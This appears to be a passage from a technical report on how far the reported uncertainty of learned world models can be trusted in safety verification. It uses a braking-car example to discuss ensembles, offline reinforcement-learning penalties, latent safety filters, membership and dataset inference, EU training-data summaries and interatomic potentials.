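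These results measure accuracy, but the randomness that reduces accuracy may help a monitor. Suppose the braking networks receive a slope reading that was zero at every training stop. An ensemble trained with a penalty on large weights would ignore the reading. On the 10% descent, its members would all predict a braking distance of about 19 m when the car needs 23 m. Networks sampled from the full posterior would each multiply the slope by a different random weight, and with a wide enough prior, their predictions would differ enough to raise an alarm. The new prior would make their predictions agree again. The training data cannot show whether variation in such an input is noise, which the networks should ignore, or affects the braking distance.

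### Ensembles whose members agree

Deep ensembles avoid the black-pixel problem because they average ordinary trained networks. Convolutional ensembles stayed above 90% accuracy on digits with added fog or changed brightness, while one type of Bayesian network fell to the level of guessing. Ensembles already had a reputation for reliable uncertainty, based largely on *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia and colleagues (2019). According to Jain and Bates, that study and a similar one found that ensembles were well calibrated on both familiar and shifted data, and good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers.

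Later results for other kinds of data are less favourable. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested graph neural networks, which use information from a node's neighbours to make its prediction. One task was to estimate traffic speeds across a road network from measurements at some of its nodes. The table compares five methods, including a baseline that predicts the mean and variance of the measured speeds for every node. The log-loss is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises both inaccurate predictions and uncertainty that is too large or too small. Lower is better in both columns.

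| Method | Log-loss | Typical speed error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant did, but its uncertainty was far too small. Averaged on a log scale, the constant prediction gave the true speeds about 2.8 times as much probability density as the ensemble did. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at measured nodes. The Gaussian process's uncertainty increased away from the measured nodes, as it should.

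On six other data sets, the ensembles did better than a constant prediction but only slightly better than a single network. In regression tasks, they typically gave test outcomes about 5% more likelihood than a single network did, and at most about 14% more. In classification tasks, the gain was less than 1%. Earlier work on images had found gains of about 20%. Most of the regression gain came from better mean predictions. When Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's mean with the variance of one randomly chosen member, the result was almost as good as the full ensemble on two of the three regression tasks.

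The ensemble members did not disagree much. The ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance was well below 1 in the regression tasks, compared with about 5 in an earlier study of images. To see whether disagreement helped more on unfamiliar data, the researchers trained on nodes with loosely connected neighbourhoods and tested on nodes with tightly connected ones. In a regression task, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, but its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%, less than before the shift. In a classification task, average precision fell from 0.62 to 0.47 and the gain remained below 1%. Likelihood is an indirect measure of disagreement, but a large and useful rise in disagreement should have produced a larger gain.

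A theorem in the same work gives a possible reason. If all members fit the measured nodes exactly, their total epistemic variance is at most

(ρ − E_min)/λ.

Here ρ limits the average roughness of the members' predictions, where roughness is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring nodes. E_min is the least roughness that fits the measurements, and λ is small if some nodes are poorly connected to the measured ones. Graph networks tend to produce smooth predictions, so their members can't disagree much. The bound does not include the true values at unmeasured nodes, so if an accident stops traffic between two sensors, smooth predictions can agree closely and all be wrong.

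There are also reasons to be cautious about the better results in the table. The task suited the Gaussian process because traffic speed varies smoothly along roads and there were no other informative inputs. The Bayesian network's prior had an initial scale 177.7 times a standard setting. The network's score shows that a graph network can report useful uncertainty, but another team might not have chosen that scale.

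### Disagreement that averaging hides

Large networks may have a related problem. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, started with several groups of networks, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured how much the averages differed. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same prediction, so the difference between them goes to zero. The total disagreement splits into

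disagreement between groups + disagreement within groups,

and averaging hides the second part. If the braking networks' predictions on ice have a standard deviation of 4.2 m, the averages of independent groups of 64 networks have one of only about 0.5 m. The error is still about 65 m. An ordinary ensemble does not lose its disagreement by adding members, as long as it compares the individual networks.

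Kirsch suggests that a very wide network internally averages many partly independent predictions, so each wide network in an ensemble already behaves like a group of networks. In tests on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less with each other on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Other explanations could also fit this result, but splitting large networks into varied smaller parts recovered some of the lost disagreement, including in modern image classifiers, which supports Kirsch's explanation.

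In the digit experiment, the gap in uncertainty between digits and pictures of clothing shrank as the networks became wider, but the AUROC for telling them apart rose slightly. An engineer could still rank images by uncertainty, but an alarm threshold set on a narrow network would have missed more of the clothing on a wide one. A bound based on the wide network's disagreement would also have been tighter without any gain in accuracy.

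### Learning the amount of uncertainty from a loss

Some developers avoid ensembles by training one network to output its own epistemic uncertainty. For example, a road classifier could output a distribution over the probability that the road is dry, such as 70% ± 14% or 70% ± 1.4%. Each road has only one label, "dry" or "wet", and both outputs give "dry" an overall probability of 70%, so a loss that scores only this overall probability is the same for both. If the loss instead averages the log-loss over the whole distribution, training favours a width of zero, because any spread around the best probability increases the average loss.

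*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) examines this approach and argues more generally that epistemic uncertainty is not a property of the data, so there is no true value for a network to learn. Most methods have settings that directly change the reported uncertainty, so its size is largely arbitrary. D'Angelo and Henning describe a Bayesian network that fitted the data well with either of two priors on its weights, but the two priors produced very different uncertainties away from the data.

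Developers can compare a model's reported uncertainty with its actual errors and adjust it to match, but they need errors measured under the new conditions. An adjustment that works for fog may not work for ice.

### What each use can rely on

The evidence best supports using reported uncertainty to rank inputs. Jain and Bates found that ensembles ranked test inputs in much the same order as the seed-related part of their bootstrap estimate, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. Together with the results for wide networks, this suggests that ensemble disagreement can still rank inputs usefully when its size is unreliable. That justifies using disagreement to choose the next road to test, since a poor choice wastes a test but does not put a passenger at risk.

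A ranking can still fail at the decisions where someone would use it. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) audited game-playing agents that predict a distribution of future scores for each action. The audit looked for states where the predicted distributions implied a trade-off in risk between the two best actions, then restarted the game 2,000 times per action to check whether the trade-off existed. Across three algorithms and three small games, the audit refuted 40% to 95% of the strongest predicted trade-offs. For one algorithm, randomly reassigning the predicted trade-offs among the audited states led to about the same share of refutations, 81% compared with 79%. In some Breakout states, the agent predicted a difference in risk even though it had already lost the ball and all 2,000 futures gave the same score.

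In a test game with known gambles, the audit confirmed at least 96% of them, and the agent's ranking closely followed their true size. In the original games, the agents' advice was sometimes useful and sometimes harmful. Where one agent claimed the largest trade-offs, it picked the safer action 81% of the time in Breakout, against 44% for a rule that ignored risk. In Seaquest, it did so only 34% of the time, against 63% for the rule. Prasad studied randomness in the games, not epistemic uncertainty, and did not test world models. The results still show why good average calibration is not enough. Rescaling the claims in the original games reduced the refutations only by shrinking the claims until they no longer identified any real trade-off.

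The evidence supports using disagreement as one of several signals for an alarm, with a threshold that engineers set separately for each trained model. The braking ensemble's alarm would still miss the descent, because all its members ignore the slope of the road. D'Angelo and Henning suggest generating inputs for which the model reports low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data, which doesn't require a list of unfamiliar inputs. For the braking networks, the generated inputs would include steep roads, which would show engineers that no training stop was on a slope. With camera images, someone would have to judge whether the generated pictures look like real roads.

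None of these experiments supports using the reported uncertainty as a bound on error outside the training data. A bound would need either an assumption that covers the new conditions, such as the slope limit L, or measured errors from those conditions. To decide where to measure, engineers could adapt Prasad's audit to find the roads where the reported uncertainty changes when the car brakes. A simulator can repeat each case thousands of times, but its results depend on its own friction model. On a real road, the engineers would have to make the icy stops missing from the training data.

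## Whether planning drives the system out of the region

A controller partly determines which situations the world model has to predict. The braking controller has little influence, because it only brakes for obstacles on whatever road the car is on. A planner has far more, because it tries out many actions in the world model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. If the model overestimates how well some of those actions will turn out, the planner is likely to pick one of them.

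### Three routes and one wrong prediction

Suppose the car can take three routes to the same place and must stop once from 15 m/s on each. The planner scores each route by the minutes it saves compared with the main road, minus 1,000 times the probability of a collision.

| Route | Minutes saved | Collision probability in the model | Score in the model | Real collision probability | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
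| Dry main road | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | −0.1 |
| Wet back road | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 |
| Icy shortcut | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.9 | Almost 1 | About −995 |

The planner picks the icy shortcut because the model underestimates its collision probability. With the correct probability, the shortcut would rank last. An overestimate would do much less harm. If the model wrongly gave the wet road a high collision probability, the planner would avoid it and the car would arrive two minutes later.

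Errors that average out to zero cause the same problem. Suppose all the routes are equally good and the model's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-looking of three routes then scores about 0.85 points too high on average, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 3.2 points too high. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. Errors are usually larger on unfamiliar routes, so a thorough search tends to pick one. An exit rate measured with human drivers would therefore be too low for the planner, which takes the icy shortcut whenever it is available.

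### Penalties and dead ends

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have worked on this problem for years. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible. In the offline version, developers have only recorded data, so they cannot correct a world model by trying the actions it recommends. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore says that such a model should not predict high rewards in regions where it has no data. Two methods from 2020 set the pattern for doing this.

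Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the model was uncertain:

1. They trained an ensemble of networks on the recorded data. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. For each state s and action a, they computed an uncertainty u(s, a).
3. They replaced the predicted reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ sets the size of the penalty.
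4. They trained a policy inside the model to maximise this reduced reward.

"MOPO: Model-based Offline Policy Optimization" proves that the penalised score of any policy is a lower bound on its real score if u, the estimate of the model's error, is never smaller than the true error. The penalty subtracted from the reward at each step is λu. Each wrong prediction changes the expected future reward by at most a constant c times the distance between the predicted and true distributions, so a penalty of that size offsets the largest possible loss. If rewards are at most 1 per step and future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, c is 100 and λ is 99. An estimated distance of about 0.01 then cancels the largest reward possible in one step.

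In practice, Yu and colleagues tuned λ and set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted, a heuristic that they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. It would not help the car, because all five braking networks predict 1 m of scatter on every road. Many later versions instead use the disagreement between the networks, which for the car is 4.2 m on ice and about 0.2 m on wet roads. The planner would then prefer the wet road if λ were above 0.75 points per metre. But if the shortcut saved 50 minutes, λ would have to be above 12, so a large enough predicted gain can always outweigh a fixed penalty.

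In one experiment, the recordings showed a simulated four-legged robot running straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's policy scored 2,531. The best recording scored 2,312, and the method MOPO builds on, which has no penalty, scored 14. The robot had to leave the recorded data to run at the new angle. Yu and colleagues wanted to allow this when the gain justified the risk, so their penalty does not keep a system inside its region.

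*MOReL* (2020) uses a hard limit instead. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a pair of state and action counts as unknown if the ensemble's predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. The developers change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no way out, and then plan in the changed model. With a threshold of 1 m, the icy shortcut would lead to HALT. If the negative reward were large enough, the planner would reject the shortcut however many minutes it saved.

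The main theoretical result for MOReL concerns how much this caution reduces performance. *Offline Learning for Planning* (2020) explains that the reduction is small if the model is accurate on known pairs, the starting states match the data, and the best policy would take a long time to reach an unknown pair. If rewards shrink by 1% per step, the term for reaching HALT is 0.90 when the best policy gets there after 10 steps and 0.007 when it takes 500 steps. The result assumes that the detector is correct, so it provides no guarantee if the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction.

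Both ideas are still in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when it enters an unknown region, much as MOReL does.

### A filter that treats uncertainty as a failure

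Robots that work from camera images need a different kind of world model. Dreamer, a widely used family of such models, compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. It can then feed each prediction back in as the next input to produce a rollout, a simulated future that needs no new images.

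Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a model's rollout can go wrong. Their simulated car headed for a forbidden area that no training run had entered. When the car reached the edge, the model predicted that it would suddenly be in a safe, familiar place elsewhere. A check on the predicted state alone would have found nothing unusual.

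They therefore measure uncertainty about each move from one latent state to the next, and build a filter that can override any other controller:

1. An ensemble of small networks predicts the next latent state. The epistemic part of the prediction's entropy, u, measures how much the networks disagree.
2. Conformal prediction sets a threshold ε from held-out runs. In most new runs from the same distribution, all but a small chosen share of the moves will have an uncertainty below ε.
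3. A state counts as a failure if a trained classifier recognises it as one, such as a toppled block, or if u is above ε.
4. Reinforcement learning inside the model estimates a value V for each state z, using V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}. Here ℓ(z) is negative in a failure state, and the maximum runs over the actions that lead to possible next states z′. A negative V means that no action can prevent a failure.
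5. During operation, the filter replaces any action that would bring V close to zero or below.

This lets the robot act before it reaches the unfamiliar region. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, a car travelling at 15 m/s needs about 16 m to stop. Once it is 10 m from a patch of ice, it can no longer avoid the ice, so V is already negative there, even though the networks agree about the dry road. The filter would have to start braking about 16 m before the ice or earlier.

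The step that sets ε from data limits only false alarms. Seo and colleagues had no labelled examples of unfamiliar moves, so the proof does not limit how many the filter misses. They measured the misses in a simulation where they knew which states were unsafe. None of the 1,000 training runs entered the failure region. The filter recognised 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states.

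In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The model's training data came from 3,000 runs, some of which failed. The table shows the results from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
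| Known failures and high uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Counting uncertainty as a failure cut the failure rate by a third compared with the older filter, but the arm still failed in one in five runs.

Seo and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, using a model trained on 720 runs, 90 of which failed. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, it collapsed less often with the new filter than with the older one. An extra rule stops the robot when even the fallback action is too uncertain. The arm kept working when a block had a new colour, but stopped when the whole scene looked very different.

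The method assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and encounters no unknown disturbance. Seo and colleagues claim no guarantee for the whole system, and they warn that the model can also be wrong about familiar moves. In one of the car simulations, safe paths around an obstacle left the area covered by training data. Seo and colleagues had to use the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, which a real robot could not do.

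### Rollouts that return to familiar states

The filter learns V from rollouts of up to 30 steps in the robot tasks, so it depends on uncertainty staying high when a rollout goes wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does. They trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated tasks, one that involved swinging up a pole on a cart and three that involved making a body run or hop. They did five training runs of a million steps for each task, and measured uncertainty with an ensemble of five networks similar to the filter's.

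For each trained model, they selected the ten starting states with the lowest uncertainty and the ten with the highest. They ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state, then repeated the same actions in the simulator to see where the body would really have gone. To allow this comparison, they had trained the model to read out the body's position from the latent state, which hardly affected its performance on the tasks.

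The error in the predicted positions grew along the rollout, whether it started from a familiar or an unfamiliar state. The ensemble's uncertainty stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same low level. The ensemble therefore detected that a single move was unfamiliar but did not track the error that built up afterwards. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and the initially large errors from unfamiliar states shrank.

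Berger and colleagues explain this with an attractor, a set of states towards which rollouts drift. On a two-dimensional map of latent states, rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards paths that were common in training. By contrast, when a model predicted joint positions directly, without images, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, so an engineer would have noticed the problem. Berger and colleagues present the maps as observations and don't yet have a formal account of the mechanism.

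The result for rewards bears most directly on planning. In 5,000 rollouts per task, the models systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave for the same actions. The policies had mostly encountered successful behaviour late in training, so the familiar states may also have been the high-reward ones. A planner would then favour the rollouts that had drifted furthest from the truth, while the ensemble's uncertainty estimates stayed low.

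Two features partly protect the filter. V depends on the worst point of a rollout, so a single move above the threshold counts as a failure even if uncertainty falls afterwards. During operation, the filter also starts from the latest image and checks the uncertainty of the next move, where Berger and colleagues found the ensemble informative. Neither feature helps with rollouts from familiar states, where the error grew even though uncertainty was low from the start. The experiments tested the uncertainty signal, not the filter, so they do not show how often this would cause a failure.

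### Doubt that accumulates

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, propose a model in which doubt about an early step carries over to every later one. Their Lucid World Model works with Dreamer-type models whose latent states consist of categories. The network's outputs for the next state serve as amounts of evidence for each category. If S is the total evidence, the doubt about a move is

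u = W/(W + S),

where W is a constant, usually 2. With S = 198 the doubt is 1%, and with S = 2 it is 50%. A standard Dreamer model in effect assigns S = 198 to every move, including moves it has never encountered. The new model has an extra term in its training loss that pushes evidence towards zero unless recorded moves support it.

The trust in a step is (1 − u)/0.99, where u is the network's doubt about that step, and the trust in a rollout is the product over all its steps. If the doubt is 40% at steps 3 and 4 and 1% everywhere else, trust falls to 0.61 at step 3 and 0.37 at step 4, then stays at 0.37 even though the later moves look familiar. Multiplying the steps this way addresses the decline in uncertainty that Berger and colleagues observed in rollouts from unfamiliar starting states. In rollouts from familiar states, trust falls only if the network assigns some doubt to each step.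 A doubt of 10% per step would reduce it to 0.24 after 15 steps.

Wen and colleagues compared the method with 17 other measures of uncertainty on four kinds of world model. In one test, replacing the actions in a rollout with random ones raised the measured uncertainty in all 16 combinations of model and task, with increases ranging from 15% to more than fivefold. The method also raised an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated running robot, typically four steps ahead.

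The results for planning are more modest. An agent in the survival game Crafter considered eight possible futures at each step and chose the one with the best score. Weighting the scores by trust reduced deaths by about 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, over 50 repetitions. In a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362, but this result comes from a single pair of runs.

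Some of the benefit comes from trusting later steps less. Discarding the least trusted fifth of predicted steps removed much of the error, but discarding the latest steps worked about as well. Among steps at the same depth, discarding by trust still removed 11% of the error on average over ten runs, compared with 4% when discarding by the entropy of the prediction. Trust adds some information beyond the length of the rollout, but not much.

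The formula for choosing actions can also understate danger, because it multiplies every predicted reward, including negative ones, by the trust accumulated so far. If the model predicts a crash with a reward of −1,000 after two doubtful steps, the formula counts it as only −370. MOReL instead assigns a large penalty to anything unknown. A safety planner could use the accumulated trust, but it would have to treat missing trust as possible harm.

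The comparison also provides some independent support for *Biased Dreams*. On the DreamerV3 model, random actions changed an ensemble's disagreement by less than 10%, even though the resulting rollouts made no sense. On a transformer-based model, the same measure rose fourfold in one task, which suggests that the problem depends on the architecture. However, this is not a replication, because Wen and colleagues did not repeat the 50-step comparison with true body positions. All the evidence for their own method comes from its developers' tests in simulators and games.

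### A region check inside the model

Suppose the specification requires the car to avoid collisions and stay in its region, and the verifier checks both conditions by running the controller in the world model. This check is circular if the neural prior leaves out ice, but adding ice does not fully solve the problem. A rollout that begins with a skid can return to states that look like ordinary braking, and the verifier then records no exit unless the uncertainty has already crossed the threshold.

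Planning also weakens the detector. Suppose the detector misses 5% of unfamiliar routes chosen at random, and the planner can choose among 100 such routes. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The planner will pick a missed route if the model overestimates its value by enough. The miss rate m in the formula for total risk must therefore be measured on exits that this planner causes. Training a policy against the detector, including the filter's fallback policy, makes the problem worse because it rewards actions whose reported uncertainty is wrongly low.

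Accumulated trust has the same form as the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, but it does not supply the missing number. Doubt depends on how training distributed the evidence, and nothing shows that doubt is at least as large as the model's real error rate on unfamiliar roads.

Giving the model new observations helps more. The models that Berger and colleagues tested were accurate from familiar states when they received an image at every step, so a verifier could check safety over only a short horizon, and the car could repeat the check as it drives. This works only if the check fails while the car can still turn back. A car going 15 m/s takes about 15 seconds to stop on ice, or 150 steps at ten steps per second, so a check that first fails on the ice comes too late.

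Where engineers can measure a condition, it is safer to check it with something the planner never uses in its search. If the check relies on a road thermometer, for example, the planner cannot gain anything by finding errors in the ensemble. Engineers would also have to recount how often the system leaves the region on real roads whenever they retrain the planner or the world model, because the search would then find different errors.

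## Whether the region can be known for pretrained foundation models

Engineers who train a learned component themselves can count the training examples in each part of its region. Many developers now start instead from a foundation model, a large network that another company has trained on broad data for many uses. A car's world model might use a vision-language model to estimate friction from a camera image, or a video model to predict what a pedestrian will do next. If the company that trained the foundation model keeps its training data secret, the engineers cannot define a region from the data or check whether the data included any icy roads.

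### Testing whether an item was in the training data

Membership inference is the task of determining from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training set. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to evaluate it. A coin flip decides whether the examiner draws a member or a non-member of the training set, and the attack scores the item. The simplest score is the model's loss on the item, because networks tend to predict an item better if they trained on it. Researchers report the AUROC, where 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

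Members and non-members have to come from the same distribution, or an attack can succeed without revealing anything about the model. Many early tests broke this rule, including the popular WikiMIA, which used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. A classifier could tell the old articles from the new ones just by counting words, without querying the model. It caught 94.7% of the members, far more than the best published attack, while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found such differences in the usual test sets for foundation models. Other kinds of data have the same problem. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, an attack on audio models scored 0.938,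 but the acoustic features alone scored 0.998.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the shuffled training data and many intermediate versions. They took a version from partway through training and compared texts it had already been trained on with texts that came later in the training data. Word counts and similar checks then scored close to 0.5, as they should, but the attacks also scored close to 0.5.

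Two other studies found more signal of whether a text was in the training data. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 reference models on different subsets of the data to learn how a model's loss on a text changes when the text is left out. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a language model with open data for every training stage. They matched texts from inside and outside the training data by date, quality and vocabulary.

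| Study | What the attack faced | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, six attacks | 0.49–0.51 |
| Hayes and colleagues | Models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each text used once | 0.55–0.70 |
| Hayes and colleagues | A 44-million-parameter model, each text used twice | 0.74 |
| Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, texts from the first and largest training stage | 0.59 |
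| Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, texts from the middle stage, including curated maths problems | 0.78 |

The last two rows are for an attack that compares the loss with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text. Its AUROC averaged 0.68 over all stages, and no other attack averaged higher. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an attack with an AUROC of 0.68 that wrongly flags 5% of non-members catches about 16% of members. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUROCs changed by up to 0.42.

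*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the usual explanation for the weak results. The model trains about once on each of a huge number of texts, so any single text leaves little trace. A text outside the training set may also share most of its sentences with one inside it, which makes the two hard to tell apart. The attack by Hayes and colleagues shows that some trace remains, but it requires many models trained on similar data, and the car's engineers could not train those models if the corpus were secret.

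For a safety guarantee, engineers need to know whether the training data contained enough images similar to those the car's camera will take. Even a perfect membership inference attack could not establish this, because it only detects whether a particular image was in the training data, and no image taken after training was.

### Testing a whole dataset

Dataset inference combines weak signals from many items to test whether a model trained on them. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) introduced it for disputes such as a writer's claim that a company trained on her books. An arbiter computes several membership scores for the suspect texts and for texts that the model certainly never trained on, then tests whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

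Researchers use similar methods to audit benchmarks for contamination, meaning that test questions have leaked into the training data. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, estimate how many items such an audit needs. Let s be the share of the set that was in the training data, and e the difference between the average scores of members and non-members, in standard deviations. To detect the leak 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

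(2.49 / (s × e))²

items. With the same normal distributions as before, an AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to an e of 0.66, and an AUROC of 0.51 to an e of 0.035.

| Share in the training data | Items needed at AUROC 0.68 | Items needed at AUROC 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 10% | 1,400 | 490,000 |
| 1% | 140,000 | 49 million |

An audit may therefore find nothing simply because the set was too small. The formula is also unreliable for small sets. In the experiments by Shihab and colleagues, the sample sizes it prescribed failed in all nine cases that had passed the checks for matched data.

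Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods for detecting whether a model had trained on given texts. Across 25 models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 checks, or 60%. One part of the study tested whether Pythia models had trained on 2,000 documents from each of four sources. Dataset inference, which compares the suspect texts with texts the model has not seen, was right in 28 of 32 checks. A variant that uses synthetic texts in place of the unseen ones was right in 12. In other tests, standard dataset inference gave false alarms when the suspect and unseen texts came from different distributions. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that unseen texts from the same distribution are rarely available in practice.

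The third method, CoDeC, was right in only 16 of the 32 checks. It measures whether the model predicts a text better after being given another text from the same dataset. If the extra text often doesn't help, CoDeC classes that kind of data as familiar to the model. It flagged the unseen test texts as well as the training texts, which is a mistake in an audit for leaks. An engineer who wants to know whether the training data contained similar material might find that result more useful. However, Zarzecki and colleagues consider the score only a coarse indicator, and a model can be familiar with a kind of text and still predict it badly.

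Suppose an audit showed that the car's vision model had been trained on a public collection of winter driving images. The engineers would know that the training data included some icy roads, but not how accurately the model estimates their friction. If the audit found no evidence that the model had trained on that collection, the model might still have trained on icy roads from another source.

### What developers must disclose

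The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the requirement on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

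| Subject | What the template requires | What an engineer still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges, such as 10,000 to 1 million hours of video | How many hours show icy roads |
| Public datasets | Names and links for those above 3% of the public data of their type | How much of each the developer kept |
| Scraped websites | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content | Which pages or videos came from them |
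| Licensed data | Whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, video or audio | What they contain |
| Dates and languages | The latest collection date and a description of the languages | How much data there is for each period or language |

The Commission treats the exact mix of sources as a trade secret and states that the template does not require it. Most of the template's aims concern copyright and other legal rights. It also aims to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data, but mainly so that they can prevent discrimination and protect cultural diversity.

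Engineers could download the public datasets named in the summary and search them for icy roads, which would show some of what was available for training. They could also use the latest collection date to rule out anything newer, such as a vehicle that went on sale afterwards. But nobody could use the summary to count the examples in each cell of friction and speed, which a certificate for the braking network would require.

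In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four published summaries as of January 2026, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though enforcement was still months away. They scored the Swiss model family Apertus highest for transparency, at 93%, and Phi-4 lowest, at 33%. The image model Bria 3.2 scored 87%, although its developer used only licensed data and the template requires very little detail about such data. A good score therefore shows that a developer completed the form well, but is weak evidence that an engineer could judge coverage from it.

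### Language models with searchable data

OLMo's developers published its training data. Researchers can search trillions of words by building a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text. A search halves the list at each step, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to match passages in a model's output with identical passages in its training data.

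Engineers could count how often "black ice" occurs and read the passages around it, but the search finds only exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. For passages longer than 15 tokens (words or parts of words), OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source. The engineers also have to think of the phrase first, so a search for "black ice" will not reveal that nobody wrote about a new road coating.

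Open data allow a stronger test than counting. Developers can remove a topic from the training data and retrain the model, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones, to see how much its predictions depend on the removed data. For a large language model, one such test could cost as much as the original training.

### Potentials trained on near-equilibrium structures

Materials scientists have worked with public training data for years, and it has helped them explain their models' errors. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and the forces on the atoms follow from how the energy changes as they move. Universal potentials are neural networks that cover most chemical elements. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) tested three of them, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on surfaces, crystal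 defects and atoms moving between sites. All three underestimated the energies and forces.

The paper traces this "softening" to the training data, which are mostly of atoms close to their resting positions. The models had trained on the same elements in different arrangements, so a list of elements would have been a misleading applicability domain. Focassio, Freitas and Schleder (2024), in *Performance Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, also found significant errors on surfaces and linked them to distance from the training data.

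Fine-tuning (further training on new data) with a single extra data point corrected much of the error. One point can be enough when a model is wrong by the same factor everywhere. For example, if a model predicts every spring force 20% too low, one measured force gives the factor that corrects all the others. The braking network's error varies with the road. Its prediction is 1% too short at μ = 0.35 and 56% too short on ice, so a correction measured at μ = 0.35 would barely help on ice.

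More data have helped too. *Universal machine learning interatomic potentials poised to supplant DFT* (2025) reports unexpectedly high accuracy on defects in metals and alloys for newer potentials trained on hundreds of millions of structures. But *Edge-scaling softening of a universal machine-learned potential* (2026) describes softening in SevenNet-Omni, a potential trained on 250 million structures from 15 open datasets, when tested on a point defect in a tiny flake of graphene. The size of a public dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether it covers a particular kind of structure, and researchers found the gaps by testing.

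### Models trained on a written prior

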